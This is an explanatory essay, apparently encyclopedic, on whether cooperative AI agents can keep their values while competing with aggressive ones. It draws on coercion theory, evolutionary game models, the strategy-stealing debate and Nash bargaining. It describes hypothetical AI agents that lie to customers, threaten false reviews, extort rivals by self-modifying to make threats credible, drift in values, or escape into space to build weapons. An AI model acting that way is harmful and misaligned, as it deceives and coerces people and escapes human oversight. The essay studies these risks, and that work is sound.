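# Whether cooperative, non-coercive AI systems can keep their values while competing against more aggressive AI systems

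## What the question asks: cooperation, coercion and three ways to lose one's values

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal for someone with little step-by-step instruction. They search, write, negotiate, buy and sell. As more people and firms use them, the agents compete with one another, and they may differ in what they are willing to do to win. It is a fairly new question whether the more scrupulous agents can survive this competition, but much of the thinking behind it comes from philosophy, economics and evolutionary biology.

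Suppose two delivery companies each leave their sales to the same thousand small shops to an AI agent. One agent quotes its company's true delivery time of three days. The other promises next-day delivery, which its company cannot provide, and when a shopkeeper hesitates, it threatens to post false bad reviews if the shop declines. Some shopkeepers believe the promise and others fear the reviews, so by the end of the year the dishonest agent's company has more customers, more money and a larger budget for the agent's next version. The honest agent's company must then decide whether to change its own agent.

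A cooperative, non-coercive AI seeks gains by honest agreement and does not use threats, force or deception to override the choices of others. An aggressive AI is willing to threaten, deceive, exploit or use force when that serves its goals. These terms describe conduct rather than ultimate aims, so an AI can be cooperative while wanting only to enrich its owner, or aggressive in pursuit of generous aims.

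### Threats, offers and the baseline

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines coercion as an effort to get something from another by threats or force. Force is usually easy to recognise, but threats are harder to distinguish from ordinary bargaining, most of which has the same form, as in "pay me, or I will not deliver".

Modern discussion of the problem starts with a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, P coerces Q under the following conditions. P wants to keep Q from some action and tells Q that P will attach a consequence to it that makes acting worse for Q than refraining. Q finds this credible and refrains, partly to avoid the consequence. A salesman's pitch meets nearly all of these conditions. The salesman and a robber differ when their proposals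 are compared with a baseline, the situation the other party would be in without the proposal. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. A robber's victim who keeps her wallet gets hurt, which does not normally happen to people who keep their wallets, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who keeps his money gets no holiday, but he would have had none without the pitch, so the salesman is making an offer. By this test, the agent with the false reviews is plainly making a threat.

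The word "normally" is ambiguous. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a person. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these two standards the statistical and the moral baseline. When the two diverge, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide in every case, but then an employer who warns a shirking worker of dismissal would be a coercer, because the worker would prefer to draw pay for nothing. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the usual starting point, made the baseline moral. On Wertheimer's account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than that person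 ought to be, often by violating a right, and it coerces only if the person has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Coercion here means threatening to make another agent worse off than a fair baseline in order to get it to comply. A statistical baseline would work badly among AI systems, because an agent that attacked its neighbours every day would make attacks normal, and its later demand for payment to stop would count as an offer. The fair baseline also has a drawback, since the parties must roughly agree on what is fair, and an aggressive agent has every reason to describe its threats as enforcing what it is owed. Nozick held that no coercion takes place if the victim refuses to comply, which is too narrow for judging an agent's conduct because a failed threat is as telling as a successful one.

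### What a non-coercive agent may still do

Refusing to trade is not coercion. An agent that tells a supplier to lower its price or lose the order leaves the supplier, at worst, without a sale it had no right to. Harry Frankfurt made a related point against Nozick, summarised in a university ethics handout, *Coercion* (2026). A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they were, but is only making them a poorer offer. The case changes if the one refusing to trade has also blocked the other party's alternatives. David Zimmerman described an employer who offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates the coercion, if there is any, more in blocking the boats than in the offer. An AI agent that ran a marketplace, stopped sellers from listing anywhere else and then offered them bad terms would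 be in the same position as that employer.

Whether an agent may warn of retaliation depends on what would provoke the retaliation and what form it would take. An agent may warn a partner that a breach of contract will end the contract and bring a claim for damages, because a party that breaks its word has no right to escape either. The agent may not warn a rival that it will flood the rival's servers with junk traffic if the rival cuts its prices. An agent that answers a rival's lies about its product with lies about the rival's product is still lying, so a cooperative agent has to find a different reply. Even a lawful act can become improper pressure when someone threatens it to enforce an unrelated demand. Kiener gives the example of a person who threatens to report another's crimes unless the other enrols in a clinical trial.

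Self-defense may involve force, such as blocking an intrusion or shutting down the program doing the damage. This force is permissible because the attacker had no right to attack. Kant defended coercion against wrongdoers on much the same ground, as a way of hindering those who hinder freedom. The permission lasts only as long as the attack, so seizing the attacker's customer records afterwards would be a new attack. Philosophers disagree about whether a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces legitimately or does not coerce at all, but the officer may do the same things either way. The same is true of an AI agent that announces in advance how it will defend itself.

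Excluding a cheat is like a utility company cutting off a customer who does not pay. If the shopkeepers in the delivery case publish the broken promises and stop dealing with the agent that made them, they withhold only business they were free to refuse. Exclusion is probably the permitted act most open to abuse. Dafoe and colleagues point out that groups which cooperate well can harm everyone outside the group, as bidders do when they collude at an auction. A group of supposedly honest agents could likewise shut out a newcomer merely for charging less. John Stuart Mill thought that excluding people from earning a living could affect them as powerfully as prison.

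How much a rival suffers does not determine whether anyone coerced it. Outcompeting a rival by doing better work is the easiest case to classify as non-coercive, although it may do the most damage. The losing firm can go bankrupt, which is worse than what many threats would cause, but nobody demanded anything of it, and it never had a right to its customers.

A non-coercive agent need not be a pacifist. Dafoe and colleagues note that punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation, and that a legal contract works by letting each party submit itself to punishment for breach. This is because, as Hobbes argued, whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the other side will follow unless some power can compel it. Whether a cooperative agent can compete while keeping its values therefore depends on which of these acts are available to it. An honest sales agent that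 can only quote true delivery times has no reply to the false reviews, but one that can also document them, warn shopkeepers, support a lawsuit and refuse joint business with the rival's company may make the rival lose more than it gained from its threats. Some of the disagreement about whether decent agents can compete probably arises because people make different assumptions about what those agents can do.

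The larger set of permissions also creates a risk, because an agent that can punish cheats convincingly has most of the skills it would need for extortion. Understanding another party means knowing its weak points, and an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

### Competition and invasion by a rare type

Competition here requires rivals, something scarce that they all want, and gains that compound, so that an agent that wins customers or computing power today is better placed to win more tomorrow. Compounding makes small differences matter. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the honest one grows by 10 percent a year while the aggressive one grows by 12 percent. After fifty years the honest firm is more than a hundred times its original size, but its share of the two firms' combined business has fallen from half to about 29 percent.

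Much competition is beneficial. Dafoe and colleagues credit it with rewarding effort, revealing private information and allocating resources efficiently. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, distinguishes competition that people set up for a purpose, as they may with markets and elections, from competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no one's purpose. The worry is mostly about the second kind.

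The prisoner's dilemma is the standard simple model of how rivals can all end up worse off. Two sellers each decide whether to advertise honestly or to lie. If both are honest, each earns 3. If both lie, buyers come to distrust both and each earns 1. If only one lies, the liar earns 5 and the honest seller earns nothing. Each seller earns more by lying whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other is honest and 1 instead of 0 if the other lies. Two sellers who care only about their own earnings will therefore both lie and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by being honest.

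Selection can produce the same result without anyone calculating anything. Imagine a large population of sales agents, 99 percent honest and 1 percent liars, who meet in random pairs to play this game. Each type multiplies in proportion to what it earns, perhaps because companies copy the agents that bring in the most money. A liar nearly always meets an honest partner and averages 4.96 per round, while an honest agent averages 2.97. After nine rounds the liars are in the majority, and as they take over, average earnings fall toward 1. Biologists call this an invasion by a rare type. Honest agents can't invade a population of liars in the same way, because a lone honest agent earns nothing while the liars earn about 1 each. A population is evolutionarily stable if it returns to its former state after a small invasion, and in this game only the population of liars does.

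The agents in this model cannot recognise a liar in advance, turn down a partner, count on meeting the same partner again or appeal to a court. They therefore lack most of the options open to a non-coercive agent, and restoring some of those options can change the result.

Selection also takes time, and Assadi observes that many practices survive although they seem to be a competitive handicap. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer. Such practices can survive at present because incomes are far above subsistence, which leaves a surplus to spend on things other than survival, and because technology changes too fast for any set of practices to stay advantageous long enough to displace all the others. Assadi doubts that these conditions will last. If growth and invention slowed, selection would have more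 time to act and people would have less surplus to spend.

### Three readings of "keeping values"

In the most literal sense, an agent keeps its values if it avoids value drift, which is a change in what it aims at through training, self-revision or the influence of other agents. Displacement occurs when agents keep the same values but lose share to others that outgrow, outsell or destroy them. Even if agents avoid both, their values may no longer determine what happens. Assadi makes a similar division in describing an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future might come about through changes in what actors prefer, changes in which type of actor dominates, or large side effects of their actions.

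Assadi's historical example, the rise of agriculture, seems to combine all of this. Farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over land. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced, and nobody had chosen that outcome for humanity.

The delivery companies show how the readings differ. Suppose the honest agent's company leaves it unchanged, and its share of the shops drops from a half to a tenth. The agent has not drifted, but it has been severely displaced. Now suppose the company retrains the agent on sales records until it lies as fluently as its rival. The company keeps its half of the market, but the agent has lost its values. In a third case, both agents are honest and evenly matched, but each company feels forced to run vans through the night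 because the other does. Neither agent has drifted or lost ground, yet the night driving continues although neither company wants it. Displacement also need not end an agent's influence. If honest agents had written the marketplace's rules before they shrank to a tenth of its trade, their values might still govern most of what happened there, much as some political constitutions have shaped events long after their authors died.

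AI changes the likelihood of drift more clearly than that of the other two. Assadi argues that advanced AI systems could preserve complicated values indefinitely, because they need not age or die, error correction can protect the stored information, and if their goals drift, it may be possible to reset them to an earlier state. Assadi also warns that digital minds that are easy to copy and modify could evolve very fast under competition. Both arguments start from this ease of copying and editing, and which outcome occurs will depend on who does the editing and under what pressure. Restoring an agent's aims from a backup would not bring back the customers it had lost. Drift is also peculiarly final, because if competition changes what the main actors want, any later chance to stop competing and choose a future will go to actors whose wants have changed.

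### Where the question comes from

The worry is older than today's AI agents. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists spreading between stars where nobody can enforce property rights and the first to arrive keeps what is there. Hanson argued that, given enough variety among colonists and enough time, selection decides how the frontier behaves. The colonists at the leading edge are those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, and on average only one of the seeds that a colony sends out survives to found another. Nick Bostrom described perhaps the bleakest version in 2004, in which digital minds lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. *Space races*, a later reply to the 1998 model, notes that settlement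 by very long jumps involves few generations and so may give selection less opportunity to act. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" applied the idea to more familiar settings; a Language Log post, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, describes it as treating many kinds of multi-agent trap as instances of a race to the bottom. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues proposed cooperative AI as a research program on how machines and people can understand one another, communicate, make commitments and build institutions. They were more hopeful about cooperators' prospects, because in both biological and cultural evolution larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. They also thought it plausible that competition between groups had driven those gains, and that it might be hard to train agents to cooperate through such competition without also training them to coerce.

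## Can agents with good values copy the methods of their rivals?

Values may matter less in a competition than they seem to, because most of them concern what an agent does with the resources it wins. An AI that wants to build hospitals and an AI that wants to make paperclips both need money, computers and energy first, and they can get them in the same ways. If the hospital builder can do whatever the paperclip maker does, its goals don't put it at a disadvantage, and it should keep roughly the share of the world's resources it started with. AI safety researchers call this claim the strategy-stealing assumption. Skeptics mostly point to methods that good agents can't copy or wouldn't want to.

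### From board games to coalitions

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about two-player games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could mark any square, ignore that mark and follow the second player's strategy, marking any free square whenever the strategy called for one she already held. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof does not show how the first player should play. It works only if both sides have the same moves and an extra move does no harm. It fails in chess, where a player can lose because the rules force her to move.

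Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, proved a related result for many players who act simultaneously. Each player chooses an action, and a rule divides a fixed prize into nonnegative shares that add up to one. The division may also depend on a fact that nobody knows. The rule treats all players alike, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor showed that if a coalition knows how its opponents choose their actions and contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact is.

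If one coalition has 99 percent of the players and its opponents have 1 percent, the large coalition can split into 99 groups, each the size of the opposing coalition. Each group then chooses its actions the same way the opponents do, but makes its random choices independently. Because the game treats all players alike, each of the 100 groups has the same expected share, so the opponents can expect no more than a hundredth of the total.

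Taylor agreed in reply to a comment that the theorem promises a large coalition only a share in proportion to its size. Some majorities cannot count on even a proportional share. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and then each player in the larger group pays a dollar to each player in the smaller one. Two of the players form a team and pick one colour each. Whatever the other three pick, the groups will be three against two or four against one. In the first case the team pays 2 dollars and receives 3, and in the second it pays 1 and receives 4. The other three together always lose money, although they are the majority. If the same game is rewritten as the division of a fixed prize, the team can hold these three, who are 60 percent of the players, to 50 percent of the prize, which is the minimum that Taylor's theorem guarantees them.

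The theorem gives minorities no useful guarantee, so cooperative agents that start out rare can't rely on it. In another of Taylor's examples, the players who choose the most popular action from a long list share a prize. If there are a thousand actions, a majority coalition can secretly pick one at random and play it together, which leaves each outsider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a share.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied this reasoning to a contest between people and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want. Suppose that people, helped by aligned AI systems, control 99 percent of the world's resources, and unaligned AI controls 1 percent. The people could split into 99 equal groups, have each group use the unaligned AI's own strategy, and expect to end up with 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. They could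 probably do better by working together to shut the unaligned AI down. The argument assumes that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use, a human group of similar size has an analogous one that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence that serves many different goals. Christiano meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and listed eleven ways it could fail.

### What the assumption requires

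Copying a rival works only if resources are worth as much to the good agent as to the rival. This is doubtful for resources whose value depends on location. An honest delivery company can copy its rival's routing software but not its warehouse beside the motorway. Taylor suggested treating an action in the model as a method for turning an agent's own situation into a plan for gathering resources, but did not know how to extract that method from another agent's behaviour.

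The good agent must also understand what its rival is doing. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that people make many mistakes an ideal strategist would avoid, including failing to grasp a rival's subtler plans. An AI that defers to its human overseer will inherit those mistakes. Christiano answered that the overseer need not choose the plan, since the instruction would be closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". Wei Dai replied that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow instructions when arguing that such an AI is safe and on broad ones when arguing that it can compete. Christiano disagreed, and they never fully settled the question, which is probably the hardest practical problem for an AI that has to answer to people while competing against one that does not.

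For copying to work, influence has to keep its value until the good agent is ready to use it. Agents that spend on hospitals today have less to invest than agents that spend nothing. Christiano thought that people who care less about the distant future would hold a smaller share of it, but would suffer this loss only once. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could be very large.

Whether a handicap happens once or recurs tends to matter more than its size. If the 99 percent gave away a tenth of their resources, they would still hold 98.9 percent of what the two camps had left. But if they grew at 10 percent a year and their rival grew at 12, like the two firms described earlier, the rival would catch up after about 255 years, despite starting with 1 percent.

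### Labor and the values that direct it

In a July 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted the difficulties by their source. He began by separating labor from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the concern is about. Human labor will almost certainly lose to AI labor in an open contest, but human values need not lose, because highly competitive AI systems could serve those values. People could even leave the earning and fighting to their AI systems and take their time deciding what they want.

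This arrangement depends on people being able to give an AI the aims they intend. If that is difficult, people who insist on it will have to accept delays or weaker systems, which researchers call an alignment tax. Carlsmith supposed that engineers had solved this problem completely, and listed several ways in which good values might still be at a disadvantage because of what they contain.

Some values forbid certain methods. An honest sales agent, for example, cannot answer false reviews with false reviews of its own. Every cooperative, non-coercive AI is restricted in this way by definition, and researchers have begun to measure how much this disadvantages it in simulated markets. However, Christiano's premise requires only an analogous strategy, so a good agent does not have to copy a method if a permitted substitute, such as exposing the false reviews, works about as well. But there may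 be no good substitute for a threat that works instantly and in secret.

Sometimes the winning method does harm. The cheapest way to run a factory might be to use workers, human or digital, who suffer. An agent with no moral rules would still have a reason to avoid this if it cared about suffering, since the harm would count against whatever it won. Many people hope that decent societies are also the most productive ones, as liberal democracies have tended to be. Carlsmith thinks a century or so of evidence from a few political systems is too little to settle whether this is true.

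Agents with good values may also have people to protect, which limits the methods they can copy. An AI that looks after people has to keep the air breathable, for example, while a rival made entirely of machines does not. The rival could also use a pandemic or a famine as a weapon without being vulnerable to the same attack. Copying that strategy would not hurt the rival and could harm the people the AI looks after.

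An agent that does not care whether its values last can skip the work of preserving them. It could release a thousand modified copies of itself while a more careful agent was still testing its first.

Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. A promise of revenge might win converts faster than an offer of fair compromise, even if the speakers are equally skilled. People cannot simply stop listening, because talking to others is also one of the main ways they work out what they value.

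Acting without caution can give an agent an advantage even when it is a mistake. A laboratory that skips safety tests may release its product a month before its competitor. It may later regret this by its own standards, but by then it could have captured the market. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave the larger example of a race to launch space probes, in which anyone who took time to reflect would start late. Christiano similarly worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

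### Contests that everyone would like to end

Two countries in an arms race may both wish to spend the money on something else, but each keeps building weapons only because the other does. Both would gain from a treaty they could trust. Such contests are negative-sum, meaning they leave the competitors with less in total than they could have had. They can ruin everyone, but nobody wants them to continue. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that more advanced societies will be better at ending them, since they may understand one another better and make more reliable promises.

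Coordination helps much less against a rival that likes the contest. Carlsmith's main example is a power maximizer, an agent that values growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith first called such agents "locusts" but came to dislike the word because it invites people to treat them as vermin. They would also have to be far more intelligent than locusts, since taking over much of space would require excellent spaceships.

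Suppose a civilisation reaches a new galaxy and can travel to the next one 1 percent faster by burning the galaxy's resources very wastefully. A civilisation that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people would hate to do this, and so would a paperclip maximizer, which needs the matter for paperclips. But a power maximizer that cared only about expanding as fast as possible would do it gladly.

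In a hypothetical example, a good civilisation and a rival compete for 100 galaxies, and either one burns 40 percent of the galaxies it reaches if it races.

| | Galaxies each side reaches | Galaxies each side has left to use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side burns | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Both sides burn | 50 and 50 | 30 and 30 |
| Only one side burns | 90 for the burner, 10 for the other | 54 for the burner, 10 for the other |

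If the good civilisation faces a paperclip maximizer, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer an enforceable agreement that left each with 50 intact galaxies to a race in which both burned galaxies and each ended up with 30. A power maximizer, however, counts every galaxy it reaches, burned or not. It gets 50 whether both sides burn or neither does, so it gains nothing from mutual restraint. The good civilisation can copy it and burn too, which is better than being left with the 10 galaxies it would have if only its rival burned. This strategy stealing preserves its half of the territory and its share of influence, as the theory predicts, but it loses 20 of the 50 galaxies it could have used, and with them much of what it wanted influence for.

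A deal may still be possible, because this particular power maximizer would accept 55 intact galaxies in return for not racing, and the good civilisation would rather have the remaining 45 than 30. But the good civilisation would be in a weaker bargaining position than with the paperclip maximizer. If talks with the paperclip maximizer fail, both sides fall to 30, so dividing the gains from agreement equally gives each side 50. If talks with the power maximizer fail, it still has 50 while the good civilisation falls to 30, so dividing the gains equally gives the power maximizer 60 and the good civilisation 40. Carlsmith's stronger claim, that coordination cannot help at all, is true of an agent that values the burning or the speed in itself, because the good civilisation has nothing to offer it in exchange for stopping. How much a good civilisation loses therefore depends on exactly what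 its rival wants, and a rival that wants "power" could want any of several things.

### How large would the speed advantage be?

One reason for optimism is that giving a self-copying probe good values would add almost nothing to its mass. The probe already has to carry engines, fuel, factories and an enormous store of technical knowledge, and the values would only add an instruction to build something worthwhile at the end. If that instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. This is much less than the distance between neighbouring stars, and would matter less than luck.

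Refusing to burn galaxies could be a much bigger disadvantage than carrying the instruction. A probe that is 1 percent slower falls 100 million light-years behind over the same journey, and its rival will have reached nearly everything first. The speed of light may limit this disadvantage. If ordinary probes already travel at 99.9 percent of that speed, burning galaxies can add at most another tenth of a percent. That would still be a lead of 10 million light-years, so the limit helps only if probes can get extremely close to the speed of light without burning galaxies.

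The good civilisation could also burn whatever it had to while the race lasted and stop when there was little left to win. The race would end because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, leaving only a limited number within reach. If there were endless unclaimed galaxies in every direction, even a speed difference of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the outcome. Nobody would gain by burning the last galaxies on the route, and these could be a large part of the total, since half the volume of a sphere lies in roughly the outer fifth of its radius.

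For this plan to work, the civilisation would have to behave like a power maximizer for billions of years and still want to stop at the end. It would also have to survive that long next to a neighbour that may prefer to take its galaxies by force.

### First strikes and the advantage of the defender

An agent can copy its rival's methods only if it survives the rival's first attack. Taylor's model leaves out the possibility of a destructive first strike, because the players act simultaneously and the prize always has the same size. If 1 percent of the players could kill the other 99 percent in a surprise attack, their small numbers would hardly matter. Any other 1 percent of the players could in principle copy the plan and attack first, but a non-coercive agent may use force only in self-defense, which in effect commits it to going second. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the extreme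 case of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread and destroy everything in its path. If it can be triggered at all, an agent with very few resources might be able to do it.

The usual reply is that space favors the defender. Things in space are far apart and take a lot of energy to reach quickly, so whoever gets to a resource first might be able to protect it using a small part of it, while an attacker would have to use far more. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes this argument about wars between galaxies in an essay excerpted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). An invading fleet must carry the fuel it needs to slow down on arrival, and that fuel also has to be brought up to speed at the start. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, the attacker must launch ten tonnes to deliver one. Projectiles that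 smash into their targets don't need to brake, so destroying a distant galaxy's defenses may be easier than taking the galaxy over.

Some of the physics is uncertain. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an anonymous critique, lists nine objections to Millidge's essay, and a major one is that laser beams spread out with distance. The objection is sound for lasers of modest size. Infrared light from an opening one kilometre wide would spread, over the 2.5 million light-years to the Andromeda galaxy, into a spot more than a hundred times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. But this probably hurts an attacker firing from another galaxy more than a defender firing at ships that are about to arrive. A more serious problem for the defender may be that the most efficient large structures in space cannot dodge, which could make them easy targets. A civilisation that had to do without them would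 give up a lot of efficiency for its safety.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80 percent chance that defense has the advantage, and concluded that leaving power maximizers entirely unchecked might lose only about 20 percent of the future's expected value. This is an informed guess, since there is no data on wars between galaxies. Carlsmith has expressed surprise at how confident people are on the subject.

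Military writers who study conflict near Earth tend to reach the opposite conclusion. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favors whichever side seizes the initiative, and that the best defense is an immediate counterattack. Kleitz accepts that this may increase the temptation to strike first, although deterrence and arms control could reduce the danger. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* likewise finds that better ways to move and supply spacecraft, better tracking of objects, and better weapons all help attackers, and it recommends more work on defensive technology. Both are writing about rival states on one planet, whose satellites are few and close together. A contest between AI systems would start under those conditions, so distance would help only the defenders who survived long enough to spread out.

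Strong defences also reward speed. If the first to reach a galaxy can hold it with few resources, a hasty civilisation can lock a thoughtful one out of most of the universe without attacking anybody. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a similar danger within the solar system, where a rule against expanding becomes a military weakness. Companies, police forces and armies may run the AI systems that protect people, and colonising space might be outside their mandate. A hostile AI that escaped into space would have no such limit and could use the resources there to build weapons, such as a very large laser, that the defenders on Earth could not match.

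### Will values and competitive success come apart?

An agent that loves work will probably earn more than one that loves the beach. But a beach lover that plans far enough ahead can work just as hard, win the competition, and go to the beach afterwards. If all agents were this sophisticated, competition would stop selecting among their values, because they would all behave the same way until the contest was over. Whatever values agents held at that point might then last indefinitely.

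The weakness in this argument is that the AI must still have its original values when it wins. An AI that competes for a long time will redesign itself or build successors many times, and each time it has to make sure that the new version shares its aims. An agent willing to be replaced by any powerful successor can skip this step. It can try stranger designs, copy itself more freely and send the copies further away. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a December 2025 talk, points out that an AI would have little reason to send a probe to a distant galaxy if it expected the probe's values to diverge on the way. A rival that didn't mind the divergence would send the probe and get the galaxy. Something similar has happened among human societies. Britain lost its American colonies, but their later success spread its language and much of its law further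 than a more tightly controlled empire might have.

Defenders of decoupling answer that checking a successor will take few of an AI's resources. An AI that can take stars apart for energy could examine a new design ten times over, and it would have reason to be careful because a mistake could leave it with a powerful enemy. It might also have to work out how to pass on its values only once, and each later upgrade would then be routine. Error correction can make accidental changes to stored goals far rarer than mutations are in living things. Opponents argue that checking gets harder as the minds become more complex. A superintelligent AI could surely check a mind like a human's in minutes, but its successor would be at least as complicated as itself, and each new kind of mind might need new theory.

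The disagreement is about whether an agent can secure its values once or must keep spending resources to preserve them. An agent that spends half its resources on a permanent solution falls to half the size of a careless rival, then keeps pace with it. If the agent must instead check its values every generation, and each check leaves it another 1 percent smaller relative to its rival, it will be half the rival's size after 69 generations, a quarter after 138, and will keep falling further behind. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the values of a single advanced AI system, so confidence in either answer seems premature. Recurring losses are most dangerous when there is plenty of unclaimed territory or a new kind of technology to exploit, because a careless agent then gains most from its head start.

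An agent that takes no care to pass on its values does not win either, because successors that have nothing in common with it are not its own kind. Selection should therefore favor some intermediate amount of care. A power maximizer that wants power for itself has the same problem as other agents, since its own copies may turn against it. Only an agent that doesn't mind who ends up with the power avoids this problem entirely.

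Competition can push an AI toward valuing money for its own sake, even if nobody designs it to. An AI that starts to value money slightly for its own sake may reinvest a little more than one that wants money only to fund hospitals. Repeated many times, that pressure would turn money from a means into the goal. The agents might not notice this value drift, because each step would look like good management.

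### Failures that favor good values

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk asked whether failures of strategy stealing could hurt bad agents just as easily. Carlsmith agreed that critics argue somewhat unfairly, because they can choose the most dangerous opponent from all possible value systems. A real tyrant may have taboos and dependents, and may hate waste as much as anyone. If power maximizers are rare and hard to create by accident, good agents may mostly face rivals with handicaps of their own. Carlsmith still worried that rules against lying and stealing could put good agents at a disadvantage against many kinds of opponent, and favors limiting some forms of competition despite the dangers.

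Millidge makes a more positive case, arguing that people who can trust one another form groups, and groups usually defeat individuals. Human kindness and fairness may therefore exist partly because they helped our ancestors to compete. An aggressive agent can copy the outward behaviour of a trustworthy one, but if others can inspect its code or remember its record, it may not be able to win the trust that makes the cooperative strategy work. Millidge also stresses that an agent more powerful than any single rival may still be weaker than all of them combined. In a world of many AI systems with other goals, all the others would have a strong reason to unite against a lone paperclip maximizer.

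This depends on no single agent being strong enough to ignore the rest, as Millidge acknowledges. Several commenters on the transcript also objected that AI systems might develop trust and loyalty among themselves but not toward people, who would have little to offer them. One compared such systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

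## Threats, extortion and credible commitments

In the contest over galaxies, the power maximizer could claim the larger share without threatening anyone, because it had less to lose if talks failed. An agent can deliberately create the same kind of advantage with a threat. If it can hurt its rival at little loss to itself, it offers not to in exchange for a larger share. Cooperative, non-coercive agents cannot respond with threats of their own, so they need another way to make threats unprofitable.

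### How a threat changes a bargain

John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining starts from the disagreement point, what each party gets if they reach no deal. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as that no other deal would be better for both parties and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. The only rule that meets all the conditions picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the parties are dividing something they value equally, unit for unit, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement adds.

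Suppose a cooperative agent and an aggressive agent have 100 units of computing power to divide, and neither gets anything without an agreement. If they split the gain from agreeing equally, each gets 50. Now suppose the aggressive agent can commit itself to starting a fight if talks fail, and that it would lose 10 units in the fight while the cooperative agent would lose 30. Agreeing now leaves the two agents 140 units better off in total than fighting, so an equal split gives each 70 more than it would have after a fight. The aggressive agent gets −10 + 70 = 60, and the cooperative agent gets −30 + 70 = 40. The threat moves 10 units to the aggressive agent even though no fight takes place.

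A threat shifts the split by half the difference between what the two sides would lose in a fight. If each side would lose 30, the threat would shift nothing. A cooperative agent can therefore protect its share by making itself harder to hurt. If better security cut its losses from 30 to 10, the split would return to 50 each. A court that reliably fined the attacker 20 would have the same effect.

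Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to situations where both parties can make threats. Each party chooses in advance what it will do if talks fail, and these two choices determine the disagreement point. An agent that rules out coercion has fewer choices, so in this theory its restraint can lower its share but never raise it.

The theory assumes that the parties must carry out their threats. Without that assumption, the aggressive agent has no reason to fight once talks have failed, because it would lose 10 units and gain nothing. Its threat works only if it is backed by a credible commitment, meaning a promise or policy that others have good reason to believe will be carried out. Repeated dealings can make a threat credible, and some strategies for repeated games let a player extort its partner round after round. An AI system might also make its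 threat credible immediately by rewriting its own code.

### Refusing to yield

The cooperative agent can also make a commitment. If the aggressor can see that this agent is committed to never accepting less than 50, the aggressor gains nothing by making a threat and only harms itself by carrying it out. The table lists the aggressor's result first.

| | Cooperative agent gives way to threats | Cooperative agent never accepts less than 50 |
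|---|---|---|
| Aggressor makes no threat | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Aggressor makes a binding threat | 60 and 40 | −10 and −30 |

An aggressor that sees the refusal policy before committing itself will settle for 50 units. It does not have to be sure of the policy. A threat could gain it 10 units or lose it 60, so threatening loses on average if the chance of a refusal is more than one in seven. A moderate reputation for refusing threats would therefore be enough for a cooperative agent to deter a rival that cares about its own losses.

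The danger is that both agents commit themselves before learning of the other's commitment. The extortionist then gets −10 and the cooperative agent gets −30 (bottom right of the table). Suppose the cooperative agent has to choose one policy for all the extortionists it may meet. Giving way gets it 40 each time. Refusing gets it 50 when the extortionist backs down and −30 when it doesn't, so refusing is better only if fewer than one in eight extortionists go ahead anyway. Some will go ahead because they committed earlier, misread the policy or think it is a bluff. A power maximizer that gains from a weakened neighbour may go ahead even if it expects a fight.

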